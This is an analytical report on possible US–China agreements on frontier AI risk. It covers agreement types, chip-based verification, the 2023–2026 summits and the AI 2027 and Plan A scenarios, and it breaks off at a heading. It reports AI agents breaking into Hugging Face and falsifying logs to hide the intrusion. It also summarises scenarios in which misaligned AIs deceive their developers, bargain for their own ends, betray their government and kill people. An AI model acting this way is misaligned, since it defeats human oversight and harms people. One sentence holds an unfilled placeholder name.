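# US–China Agreements on Frontier AI Risk: When They Might Come and Whether They Are Feasible

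## Kinds of agreement and what makes one feasible

The United States and China develop most of the world's frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Many proposals for reducing the dangers of these systems need the two governments to agree on something. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) notes that AI became a topic for their presidents only in 2023. Cooperation between the governments has lagged well behind cooperation between their scientists. Will the two governments agree on anything that lowers the risk, and will they do it in time?

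Whether an agreement is feasible depends largely on what counts as one. On 20 November 2026 President Trump told reporters that he and President Xi Jinping would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026) reports that nobody has announced what the guardrails are, when negotiations would start or how the rules would apply. Earlier that month Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Both men could be right, because a promise to work out guardrails requires little more than an announcement, while a treaty that caps AI development would probably require foreign inspectors inside data centres.

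Since September 2026 the US government has used "super intelligence", or SI, as its name for AI in general, and the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" between the US and China is about AI in that broad sense. Researchers use "superintelligence" much more narrowly, to mean AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly every mental task.

### Five kinds of agreement

The least demanding agreement is a regular dialogue, which can begin with a joint statement that has no legal force. Officials reveal how they see the risks and perhaps how they test their own models, but they give up little beyond their time. Before the November 2026 round, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported. Even this may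 prove difficult, because the two sides could compare their testing at length without discussing the same risks. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) found that both countries value testing, but that Chinese evaluations give less attention to capabilities that bear on national security and more to politically sensitive content.

An incident channel is an agreed line through which one government warns the other of a dangerous AI event. Each government gives up the option of staying silent about an accident. It must reveal that a system failed and roughly how, which is embarrassing and tells a rival something about what the system can do. The rules and staff behind the line matter more than the line itself. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told the US broadcaster VOA that each government would first need rules obliging its own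 AI companies to report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on a threshold for warning each other, and would probably need technical staff to run the channel. Either an understanding between ministries or a treaty could set this up. The 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, cited in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026), turned a similar duty to warn into binding law.

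In a declaratory commitment, usually a statement by leaders, governments promise to do something or refrain from it, but they agree on no means of checking and reveal nothing. What they give up depends on how precise the wording is and how much breaking the promise would harm them. The November 2026 meeting produced an example. Bessent said that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then spoke more narrowly of "no major military operation" without a human (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The narrower phrase leaves out most of what armies do from day to day. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the commitment would work in practice.

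One could rank these agreements differently. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sketches a path to a full treaty that starts with a declaration by the heads of state and adds secure communication channels at the next stage. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US nonprofit that wants a halt to the development of superintelligence. The paper's order makes sense if agreements are ranked by the effort they take, since a declaration needs no staff or reporting rules. A declaration ranks above a channel only if they are ranked by how much each party promises to give up.

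An exchange of data or notifications goes further because the parties share information routinely, whether or not anything has gone wrong. In the second stage of the path that Scher and colleagues describe, the two governments would give each other confidential yearly disclosures about their most consequential AI systems, covering each system's purpose, capabilities and hardware, and the location and size of the data centres. They would also give notice before very large training runs. The models and their algorithms would stay secret. A list of data centres is still sensitive, since it shows a rival how quickly the country can advance in AI and, in a war, which sites to attack. The parties could set up such an exchange through a memorandum, or through a binding agreement if they want the duty to survive a change of government.

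The most demanding kind is a verified limit, a cap or ban on some AI activity with agreed means of checking compliance. It can be narrow, or it can go as far as a halt. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sits at the far end. It would

- prohibit training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation) and require approval and monitoring for those above 10<sup>22</sup>;
- forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a leading Nvidia chip, outside monitored facilities, about $500,000 worth at 2025 prices;
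- restrict research that would make general AI models more capable.

Several well-known models are already slightly above the upper limit, so the draft would stop development roughly where it stood some time ago. Its proponents acknowledge that the world would forgo useful AI, the United States would cede its lead, inspections might leak secrets, and industry and financial markets would bear losses. A limit like this would almost certainly be a treaty, and under the US Constitution a treaty needs the votes of two thirds of the senators present.

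### The risks, and why limits fall on chips

Loss of control means that AI systems act in ways their developers did not intend and cannot readily stop. VOA, citing Reuters, reports that in July 2026 nearly 700 agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) built with models from the US company OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and falsified logs to hide it. In an AI-enabled attack, a state, criminal or terrorist deliberately uses AI to hack infrastructure or help build a biological weapon. Either could lead to military escalation if one side mistakes the other's accident for an attack. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times, sees this risk as the main reason for a hotline. Without one, he argues, it is unclear how Washington or Beijing could assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

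The race also gives each government a reason to go easy on its own companies, because it fears falling behind. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) argues that this already happens. US technology lobbyists turned back a push for regulation by arguing that strict safety rules would hand the country's advantage to China, and the Chinese government retreated from stricter proposals amid talk that failing to develop was the greatest threat to security. A hotline does not reduce this pressure. Data exchange might help a little if it showed each side that the other was less advanced than it feared, but only a limit that both can check removes the reason to hurry.

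Nearly every proposed limit works through compute, the processing power used to train and run AI, which analysts measure in chips or in FLOP. Chips are physical objects that an inspector can count, whereas algorithms are ideas and a trained model is a file that anyone can copy. Scher and colleagues think verification is practical because AI chips are expensive and specialised, frontier work takes thousands of them, and few companies can make them.

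Counting them is not enough, however. Finke (2026) observes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that a cap on training compute does not pause AI, because better data and algorithms would keep improving models below the cap. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. At that pace, in a little over four years, a training run below their lower threshold, which nobody would monitor, could produce a model as capable as one trained with 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP today. Their draft therefore restricts research too. That idea is far less popular, and inspectors would have to enforce it through interviews and whistleblowers.

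### Four dates

"The US and China will agree by 2028" is an ambiguous forecast because an agreement has at least four dates. First talks begin when officials meet to discuss the subject. The announcement comes when leaders say they have agreed, with or without a text. Entry into force is when the obligations become binding, which for a treaty usually requires domestic approval first. Working verification begins when each side can detect the cheating it most fears.

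News reports mostly give the date of the announcement, which can come well before the other dates. The two presidents announced an incident channel in September 2026. In November, The Straits Times quoted an investor, Stephen Wu, who was still asking whether an "incident" meant a stolen model, an intrusion or a market crash, and who would be at each end of the line. The "joint guardrails" have only been announced so far. By definition, a declaratory commitment never reaches the fourth date.

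Agreement and verification can also come in either order. In the path that Scher and colleagues lay out, the two countries test their methods for checking chip use before the formal agreement takes effect, so that verification is ready when the limit begins. For anyone worried about risk, the date that matters is when a limit is both in force and verifiable. Scher and colleagues worry that AI systems will automate AI research and that progress will then speed up sharply, which implies a rough deadline. Writing in late 2025, they cited independent experts whose median dates for that automation ranged from 2028 to 2033. If leaders announced a treaty in 2029 but could not verify it until 2034, verification would come after all of those dates.

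### Feasible in what sense

People who call an agreement infeasible may mean that nobody could check whether the parties were complying, that leaders would not sign it, or that it would not last. The evidence for each claim is different.

Technical feasibility depends on whether each party can check that the other is complying. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) defines verification mechanisms as processes or tools that give one party greater confidence that the other is following the rules, and it assumes an opponent willing to spend billions of dollars on defeating them. Many measures have been proposed. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) sorts those in eight proposed agreements, and a single source among them lists up to a hundred. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that international proposals depend on tools, such as meters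 built into chips, that do not yet exist at the standard a treaty would need. Scher and colleagues nevertheless believe that their treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now. The two views are compatible because the draft treaty starts with human inspectors who have continuous physical access to the chips. Getting governments to accept those inspectors is a political problem, and it may be no easier than building the tools.

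An agreement is politically feasible if both leaderships want it enough to accept the constraints it would impose. So far, a verified limit doesn't meet that test, and Scher and colleagues say so of their own proposal. Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, said that the modest results of the September 2026 summit may already be close to the most the relationship can support, according to VOA. He argued that the United States is ahead and China is near enough to believe it can catch up, so neither has much reason to stop. Finke puts the gap at around seven months. A warning shot, meaning a harmful or alarming AI event short of catastrophe, might change what leaders are willing to do. But the Hugging Face break-in was alarming enough to count as one, and it was followed by a dialogue and a hotline rather than a limit.

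Durability is the sense of feasibility that gets the least attention. Finke argues that unless signatories can switch off each other's chips, they will comply mainly to protect their reputations. States are also more willing to join an agreement that is easy to leave. Finke proposes four months' notice of withdrawal, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre took about that long and signatories need time to respond if a country outside the agreement starts building. Scher and colleagues want twelve months, during which the departing state would surrender or disable its large chip clusters. It seems unlikely that either the US or China would accept that clause, or honour it after deciding to leave.

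A limit may become harder to sustain over time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause as a game between a leading country and a follower, in which cooperation holds as long as the monitoring needed to deter a secret breakout costs no more than either side gains from cooperating. Because compute keeps growing during the pause, the later a secret project starts, the faster it can reach the frozen frontier and the less time the other side has to react. In the paper's calibration, safety research that both sides match and verify keeps the pause supportable until month 25.5, and halving the cost of monitoring extends that to month 31.8. These figures are not forecasts, but the mechanism is plausible, and it suggests that a pause that doesn't limit chip production needs steadily better monitoring to remain supportable.

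Lesser agreements also have weak points. Triolo told VOA that an incident channel could stay useful in tense periods, but that its survival would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. Any agreement also depends on the wider US–China relationship. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) saw new US curbs on AI chips, an unfinished tariff deal and shifting politics in Washington as tests of that relationship.

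### Scenarios, exercises and base rates

No government has negotiated a verified limit on frontier AI, so the evidence about such limits is indirect. Much of it comes in three forms.

A scenario is a detailed story, with specific dates, of how events could unfold, written to test or recommend a course of action. It can expose a missing step in a plan, but each added detail makes the whole story less likely to come true.

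A tabletop exercise is a structured game in which people play governments or companies and decide how to respond to events. The players may do things no single author would have thought of, but they know nothing real is at stake.

A base rate is how often, or how fast, something has happened in comparable past cases, which are called the reference class. The choice of reference class can determine the result in advance, because hotlines and arms treaties have very different histories.

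## What the United States and China have agreed on AI, 2023–2026

In three years the two governments have agreed to talk about AI, to warn each other of dangerous accidents and to keep humans in charge of certain military decisions. The only AI texts both have endorsed word for word are multilateral. Each government wrote its own account of what they agreed between themselves, except for the most recent promises, for which there is only an American account. Nobody can check whether either side keeps any of these commitments.

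| Date | Occasion | Content on AI | Written text | Means of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Summit at Bletchley Park, UK | Frontier AI could do catastrophic harm; governments should cooperate on the risks | Joint declaration with 26 other countries and the EU | None |
| May 2024 | Talks between officials, Geneva | Exchange of views only | Separate accounts, no joint statement | None |
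| November 2024 | Biden and Xi, Lima | Humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Same point in both governments' accounts | None |
| May 2026 | Trump and Xi, Beijing | No commitment in the US account | US fact sheet without any mention of AI | None |
| September 2026 | Trump and Xi, Washington | Regular dialogue; incident channel | Two separate texts, almost identical on AI | None |
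| 19 November 2026 | Trump and Xi, Shenzhen | By the US account: humans involved in major military actions, and "joint guardrails" to come | None for either promise | None |

### Bletchley, Geneva and Lima

Britain held the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park and invited China. The United States and China both endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, which warns that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm, whether deliberate or accidental. The declaration requires almost nothing of its signatories, so there is nothing to verify. But it put both governments on record as accepting that the risk exists, which is the premise of later talks.

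Two weeks later, Presidents Biden and Xi met in California and agreed to open government talks on AI. Their officials met six months after that, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans wanted to discuss the risks of advanced systems and complained about Chinese misuse of AI, while the Chinese complained about US restrictions on their AI industry. The officials issued no joint statement and did not meet again before Biden left office.

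The presidents made more progress than their officials. In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The promise required little of either country, since this was already US policy and neither country had shown any wish to let a machine decide. But it was narrow and clear, and each government published it, so neither could later claim to have meant something else. Earlier that year, each country had co-sponsored the other's resolution on AI at the UN General Assembly.

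The subject then largely disappeared from the bilateral agenda. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, China signed the closing declaration, but the new Trump administration refused to.

### From Beijing to Washington

When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, people again expected an outcome on AI. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* describes AI safety as a major issue for the visit, along with export controls and supply chains. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) lists 200 Boeing aircraft, at least $17 billion a year in farm purchases and two new boards for trade and investment. It does not mention AI, which suggests that if the presidents reached any understanding on the subject, the American side did not think it worth announcing. Fudan University (2026) published a more positive reading,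 in which the meeting helped to bring AI into a more pragmatic framework for strategic dialogue.

On 21 July, Reuters reported plans for an AI dialogue, according to Asia Times (2026). The two governments assigned the dialogue to their trade negotiators, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who met in New York on 20 September. That day's report from the Chinese state news agency, published by China Daily as *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), covered AI only in its last sentence.

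It is unclear whether that meeting was the first round of the dialogue. China's commerce ministry counts it as the first. According to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, the ministry said that He and Bessent had set up the dialogue within the existing trade consultations and had already held the first session. The White House wrote of the "next" exchange, which implies the same. But Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* cites the US administration as placing the inaugural talks in November. If the September meeting counts, the dialogue began as an agenda item in tariff talks, a few days before the presidents announced it.

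#### The two September texts

The White House published its fact sheet late on Friday 25 September, and the Chinese government published its own text the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both, and the AI passages are nearly translations of each other. In both, the governments announce a dialogue for exchanging views on risks and benefits and agree to establish a channel for incidents. The Americans wrote that the two countries had "established" the dialogue and would hold the next exchange "by" November, while the Chinese wrote that they had agreed on establishing it and would hold the next exchange "in" November. Differences this small suggest that negotiators settled the language together beforehand, so there is decent evidence for the September commitments even without a joint document.

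The US and Chinese accounts differ on what to call the technology. Trump had renamed AI "super intelligence" only that Tuesday, according to Cooperativa's *China y EE.UU. lograron acuerdo sobre carbón y abrieron canal de diálogo* (2026). He dislikes "artificial" because it makes the intelligence sound "fake", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). After the talks he posted that Xi "seemed to like" the new term. The White House stated in its fact sheet that the two leaders had agreed to use it, but China's text used "artificial intelligence" throughout. When reporters asked, the Chinese foreign ministry replied that it attached importance to the US position and respected the US wording. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, this reply neither confirmed nor denied Trump's version.

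The name made little practical difference. The episode matters more because it shows that American accounts can overstate agreement. Both sides published something on this point, and the American account described a polite reaction as an agreement. For Shenzhen, there is often no Chinese text to check the American account against.

In September, the two armed forces also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", according to the Chinese list of results in Beijing Review's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026). If an AI accident looked like an attack, officers would probably use these military lines first, so the memorandum may matter as much as the AI channel. The summit brought no major breakthrough, but CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that analysts valued the new working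 groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating.

### How the agent incidents entered the talks

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between the Beijing and Washington summits. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), the attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and the company concluded on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. Hugging Face had disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had also breached a government health data portal, VOA reported.

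The White House announced an incident channel 74 days after the attack ended. The Biden administration and China took more than twice as long just to hold the Geneva meeting after their presidents had agreed to it.

But judging by the 74 days alone probably overstates the incident's role. Reuters reported the planned dialogue on 21 July, a day after OpenAI traced the attack to itself. Governments rarely prepare a new subject for their presidents in a day, so the plan very likely came first.

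The incidents more plausibly shaped the hotline. CNA reports that the US proposed an AI "notification mechanism" in September, and *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Bessent concentrated on the channel in the meetings just before the summit. Bessent also named uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups as subjects for future rounds. Neither government mentioned an incident in the AI passage of its September text, so the link is inferred from the timing and from what Bessent emphasized.

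The Hugging Face attack also shows a weakness in the idea of a warning line. For a week after the attack ended, OpenAI did not know that its agents were responsible. If the target had been a Chinese company, the US government would have had nothing to report that week, when the Chinese government would most have wanted an explanation. A useful line would have to carry questions as well as warnings, and the government that received a question would need the power to get a fast answer from its own companies.

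There is no public definition of an incident either. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country was a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected a higher threshold, such as an accidental AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His Brookings colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents during research from deliberate attacks, and thought that anything affecting the command of nuclear weapons should reach both leaders quickly. If Hugging Face had been in China, the break-in there would probably have produced an alert under Triolo's trigger but might not have under Chan's.

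### Shenzhen, 19 November 2026

On 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit, Trump and Xi met again for about an hour (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The accounts of what they supposedly agreed on AI come from American officials who spoke to the press that day and the next.

On the day of the meeting, Trump told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted moderate regulations for safety and would work on them together. At a press conference on 20 November, he said that they would create joint guardrails. He also announced there that he would forbid US companies to build data centres abroad, and admitted that he had not yet discussed this with his advisers, according to TVN24's *Trump i Xi porozumieli się w sprawie AI*. This is a reason not to assume that the two governments had negotiated a text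 on the guardrails, though it doesn't prove that Trump improvised those too.

Bessent gave the most specific account the same day on CNBC. He said that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". He counted this among the main achievements of the trip and insisted that competition over AI would not affect it. VOA noted that the understanding did not appear in any written statement released after the talks.

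In the days after the Shenzhen meeting, only China's readout (its official summary of the meeting) was public, and the White House had not released one when CNA published its report. In the passages CNA quotes, Xi and Trump agreed to draw up an action plan for a stable relationship, and Xi said the two countries should keep AI under human control. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a version from the Chinese state news agency in which Xi also called for joint work to prevent security risks from AI. None of these passages concerns guardrails, regulations or weapons.

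Xi may well have said what Bessent reported. He had accepted the nuclear version of the promise two years earlier, and "human control" is his own phrase. But a general wish to keep AI under human control is very different from a rule about military operations, and the September dispute over a name showed how easily an American account can blur that difference. Until the Chinese government confirms the military understanding in its own words, one should treat it as a US report of a conversation.

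Even if confirmed, the commitment would be looser than the one from Lima, because neither government has defined "major" or "involved". An officer who approves every AI recommendation within seconds could still count as involved. The commitment would also apply much more often, because conventional operations are far more common than decisions about nuclear weapons. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that China's army wants AI so that it can decide faster than its opponents. He warned that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on AI recommendations.

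### Has the dialogue met, and does the channel work?

The two governments had promised another round of the dialogue for November, and observers expected it at or around the Shenzhen summit, but it did not take place there. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report in the Taiwanese newspaper UDN, gave the date as 27 November and described online and in-person preparatory meetings within the trade consultations. No second outlet confirmed the date. On 24 November, a picture caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next dialogue as scheduled for that month. As of that day, the round was later than some observers had expected but not yet late under the September texts.

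Oddly, the presidents promised guardrails and a rule on military AI before the responsible officials had held the round of talks meant for exchanging methods of testing models. This order can work, since officials often move faster once a leader has made a commitment. But working-level officials had not yet checked whether the two sides meant the same thing by these promises.

The incident channel was in a similar state. In a speech on 10 November, reported by The Straits Times, Bessent said the two sides had agreed to establish it. If one country's own models were involved in a serious incident, he explained, its government should be able to alert the other quickly. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. By 24 November, neither government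 had announced a contact point, a test or a first use. A channel could exist in private, since governments do not always publish how their hotlines work, but companies would have to know what to report and to whom, which is hard to arrange in secret.

Bessent's phrase about each side's own models also does not settle how to treat open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Several leading Chinese models are open-weight. If criminals in a third country used one to attack an American hospital, it is unclear whether China would have to warn the United States, or would even know about the attack before the Americans did.

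#### What has moved fast and what has not

Announcements came quickly in 2026. Officials held a first session two months after the press learned of the plan, and the presidents endorsed both the dialogue and the channel within the same week. Eight weeks later, they added an oral commitment on military AI. Before the first session, the two governments had gone 28 months without dedicated talks on AI, from Geneva to New York. The pace seems to depend heavily on whether the presidents are meeting. They met in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen within about six months, and each summit gave officials a deadline.

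None of the official texts since 2023 contains a more demanding commitment, such as a cap on training or on chips, a duty to disclose data about AI systems, or a right of inspection. Bessent's plan to swap practices for testing models before release comes closest, but it would be a voluntary exchange of methods rather than of facts about particular systems. Gilad Abiri argues in Caixin that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. That would at least be a substantive rule that each government could impose at home, but neither has publicly raised it with the other.

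It would be a mistake to estimate how long a verified limit would take from the 74 days it took to announce an incident channel. Two months after the announcement, the channel still had no visible arrangements for operating it, and neither government has started work on a verified limit.

### What each government wants

Trump's position has shifted, at least in its wording. Before the September summit, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and, again speaking for Xi, added that this was China's position too, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). At the White House that week, Xi called for both countries to manage AI and keep it under human control. Trump also said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In Shenzhen, he told the assembled leaders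 that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and anything that would control or stifle it. He called the technology almost entirely good, with some bad elements that need watching. A day later, he promised joint guardrails with China.

These statements can be reconciled if the emphasis is on "globalist". Trump seems to object to international bodies that would bind the United States, and a private understanding with Xi is not one. That reading leaves room for more bilateral arrangements like the one in September, but much less for a treaty with an international inspectorate. Trump is also not about to propose a cap on AI, since he rejects anything that would "control" it.

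Bessent has set out the American aims in more detail: to guard against shared risks, prevent misunderstandings, compare testing practices and keep human judgment in command. But he also told CNBC that US laboratories must keep their lead, as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers already use, according to a Reuters report on the news site AsiaOne. Talks about accidents are compatible with that aim, but an equal limit on both countries would be hard to reconcile with it because it would stop the stronger side from pulling further ahead.

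Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the bilateral dialogue an important pathway for AI governance but said the United Nations should have the central role, Yeni Şafak reported. Trump rejects a central UN role. China has also been building support elsewhere, and at its AI conference in Shanghai in July it formed partnerships with 28 countries, most of them from the Global South, according to Asia Times.

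Xi talks mostly about coordination and human control, and he has not said in public what either would require of Chinese companies. China Daily's 12 November editorial, *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026), called for putting cooperation first and keeping competition within bounds. It also described US policy as contradictory for promoting cooperation on AI while restricting technology exports to China. The Chinese delegation had made much the same complaint in Geneva in 2024, when the United States had a different president.

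Each side also seems to believe the other entered the talks out of weakness. Asia Times found Chinese state media and commentators claiming that the Trump administration sought the talks because it feared losing the AI race. American officials say the United States is ahead and intends to stay ahead.

### The chip rule of 16 November

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its controls on advanced AI chips. Chinese companies that cannot buy the best American chips can rent them over the internet from data centres in other countries. The new rule requires a licence to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies headquartered in the United States. It took effect on 19 November, the day the presidents met.

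China's commerce ministry replied on 17 November that it was strongly dissatisfied and would take countermeasures if the US government pressed ahead, CNA reported. China had taken countermeasures before. In September 2025 the United States extended export restrictions to the subsidiaries of companies on its blacklist, and the next month China imposed broad controls in response on rare earths, the metals that many electronic and military products need. Both governments then suspended those measures as part of a trade truce.

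In Shenzhen, the two sides avoided fighting about chips in public. Trump did not mention them in his opening remarks, China left them out of its readout, and Xi asked that both sides manage the differences they cannot yet resolve. According to US media, Trump had also held back some tougher measures. "I don't think you want to insult China just before you get there," he told reporters on the day the rule came out.

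The rule is an obstacle to trust partly because of who wrote it. Mint reported that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and drafted it, although it carries the Commerce Department's name. Bessent runs the Treasury and leads the American side of the AI dialogue, so He Lifeng will be discussing shared risks with the man whose department has just cut Chinese companies off from rented chips. This looks consistent from the American side, since Bessent thinks that talks and a technological lead both reduce danger. The Chinese side has little apparent reason to accept that view.

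[Name and post to be confirmed] left after confirming a relationship with a suspected Chinese agent whom the US government is investigating for possible chip smuggling. Bessent had already complained that the Commerce Department was slow to restrict some exports by Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. Guo Shan of Hutong Research told CNA that the scandal had probably reduced the chance of talks on AI safety, because the Chinese government no longer knew whom to talk to.

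American policy on chips is also inconsistent. China may still buy the H200, an older Nvidia chip, under licence, and Trump suggested in November that it might get the more advanced Blackwell chips in two or three years. But on 20 November he called past exports of advanced chips "destructive". Bessent said that Chinese companies were ordering few H200s because they wanted to build up a domestic supply, and he thought them many years behind. A larger domestic supply could substantially affect a verified limit in the longer term, because the more of its own chips China makes, the less the United States can learn about Chinese AI from American export records.

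### Before the G20 in Miami

Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time in 2026 in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Reuters, in a report carried by AsiaOne, listed two pieces of unfinished business for that meeting, neither of them about AI: tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction and the future of the trade truce, which expires on 10 January 2027.

The truce still matters for AI because the AI dialogue is part of the trade consultations, and the same two men lead both. This helped in September, when the AI talks could start at a trade meeting that was already scheduled. But the dialogue has no institution of its own, so if the tariff talks collapse, the AI talks will probably stop too, whatever either government thinks about the risks. The truce expires just as the new Congress convenes in January, after Democrats won both chambers on 3 November.

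## Written scenarios of a deal

Neither government has started work on a verified limit, so any step-by-step account of how they might reach one is fiction. The most detailed accounts come from the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters led by Daniel Kokotajlo, which published a forecast in 2025 and a plan in 2026. In both, the United States and China strike a deal. The deal in the forecast comes after they have built superintelligence, while the deal in the plan is meant to delay it.

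### AI 2027: a deal that comes too late

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) imagine a race between one American and one Chinese company. They started from the present, repeatedly asked what would happen next, and threw away whole drafts until they had a story they found plausible. In their first ending, the race continues. They then wrote a more hopeful ending from roughly the same starting point.

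The race is to automate AI research. The American company, called OpenBrain, uses its own models to improve its algorithms, and by early 2026 they make this work 50% faster. China is short of chips. It smuggles some, buys older ones and makes others that are about three years behind, which together give it about 12% of the world's AI-relevant compute. Its best company is about six months behind OpenBrain. In mid-2026 the Chinese leader begins to nationalise AI research and gathers almost half the country's AI compute for a single effort.

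The two endings diverge in autumn 2027, when OpenBrain's researchers find evidence that their newest model is working against them. A small committee of executives and officials must decide whether to keep using it.

In the race ending, they keep using the model, and its successor is superintelligent within months. Both countries build up AI-run forces and don't make a deal until 2029. They agree to replace their existing AI systems with a new one, which those systems will design together and which will enforce the peace. Neither government realises that its own system is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers never intended. The AIs have in effect bargained with each other on their own behalf, and in 2030 the new AI kills nearly everyone.

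In the slowdown ending, the committee goes back to a safer model and accepts the delay. The two governments explore a deal in December 2027 but do not conclude one until July 2028. By then the United States has a superintelligent system that obeys the people in charge of it, and far more compute than China. China has a weaker, misaligned system but could still make a conflict very damaging. The AIs again do much of the bargaining, and China's AI secretly betrays its own government in return for resources in space. The treaty ends the arms race, and both countries start replacing their chips with tamper-evident ones that block unauthorised AI.

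The deals come late because of how the scenarios set up the race. Until 2028 the American leaders are ahead, the Chinese leaders think they can catch up, and neither side can verify what the other is doing. Superintelligence changes both conditions, since it makes war frightening enough to avoid and helps to build the technology for verification. But a limit on AI is most useful before anyone has built superintelligence, and both deals come after that. The humans also depend on AI advisers to tell them what the treaty will do, so the value of their agreement depends on whether the advisers are honest.

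### Plan A, step by step

The AI Futures Project's second scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, describes what the group thinks the two governments should do instead. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported its release on 9 July 2026, two days before OpenAI's agents began their attack on Hugging Face. The AI Futures Project's announcement, *AI 2040*, calls the scenario "a recommendation, not a prediction", but the group considers it plausible enough to aim for. In the story, decisive action by the two governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

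Scott Alexander, who co-authored the 2025 scenario and wrote some of the text of Plan A, explained in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the United States makes only good choices in the scenario, while every other country behaves as it would in real life and tries to thwart the Americans when it has a reason to. Plan A can therefore help answer whether China might accept a sensible offer. It can't show that an American president would make one, because it assumes that one does.

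#### From alarm to agreement

Pressure for the deal builds gradually, without a single disaster to set it off. In an 80,000 Hours interview, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo described the scenario's 2027 and 2028 as much like the present, with more capable AI agents that still need human managers. The companies grow richer and people begin to feel the effects on jobs, until AI is the main issue of the 2028 US election. Alexander adds several "Mythos moments", named after a powerful model from the US company Anthropic. These convince the government that events are getting out of control, but its analysts still warn that China will pull ahead if the United States slows down alone. So the president proposes that the two countries regulate AI jointly.

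In this scenario, the two countries strike the deal in 2029. A new US president takes office that January, so the negotiators have less than a year to get from a proposal to a halt in training. It took six months just to arrange the Geneva talks of 2024.

#### Declaration and pause

First, each country declares where its AI chips are and lets the other inspect them. Kokotajlo estimates that about 99% of the compute useful for AI progress is in large data centres, which are hard to hide. Alexander describes how the governments would account for the rest. Inspectors can follow new chips from the factory, because so few factories make advanced AI chips, and they can use sales records to find most of the old ones. The team expects this to locate 98.5% of existing chips and assumes that China hides the remainder.

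Then all new training stops for about six months. Engineers alter the existing data centres so that they can serve customers but not train large models, while builders put up new ones with monitoring equipment. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the governments could begin without new technology by sending people to check that the chips are cold and switched off. That would be very expensive because the idle chips would bring in no revenue.

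He estimates that a crash programme would need six to eighteen months for the new facilities, so the scenario's pause is at the short end of his range. An eighteen-month pause would be much harder for a president to defend, especially if the equipment for keeping customer services running was also late.

#### Restart under shared transparency

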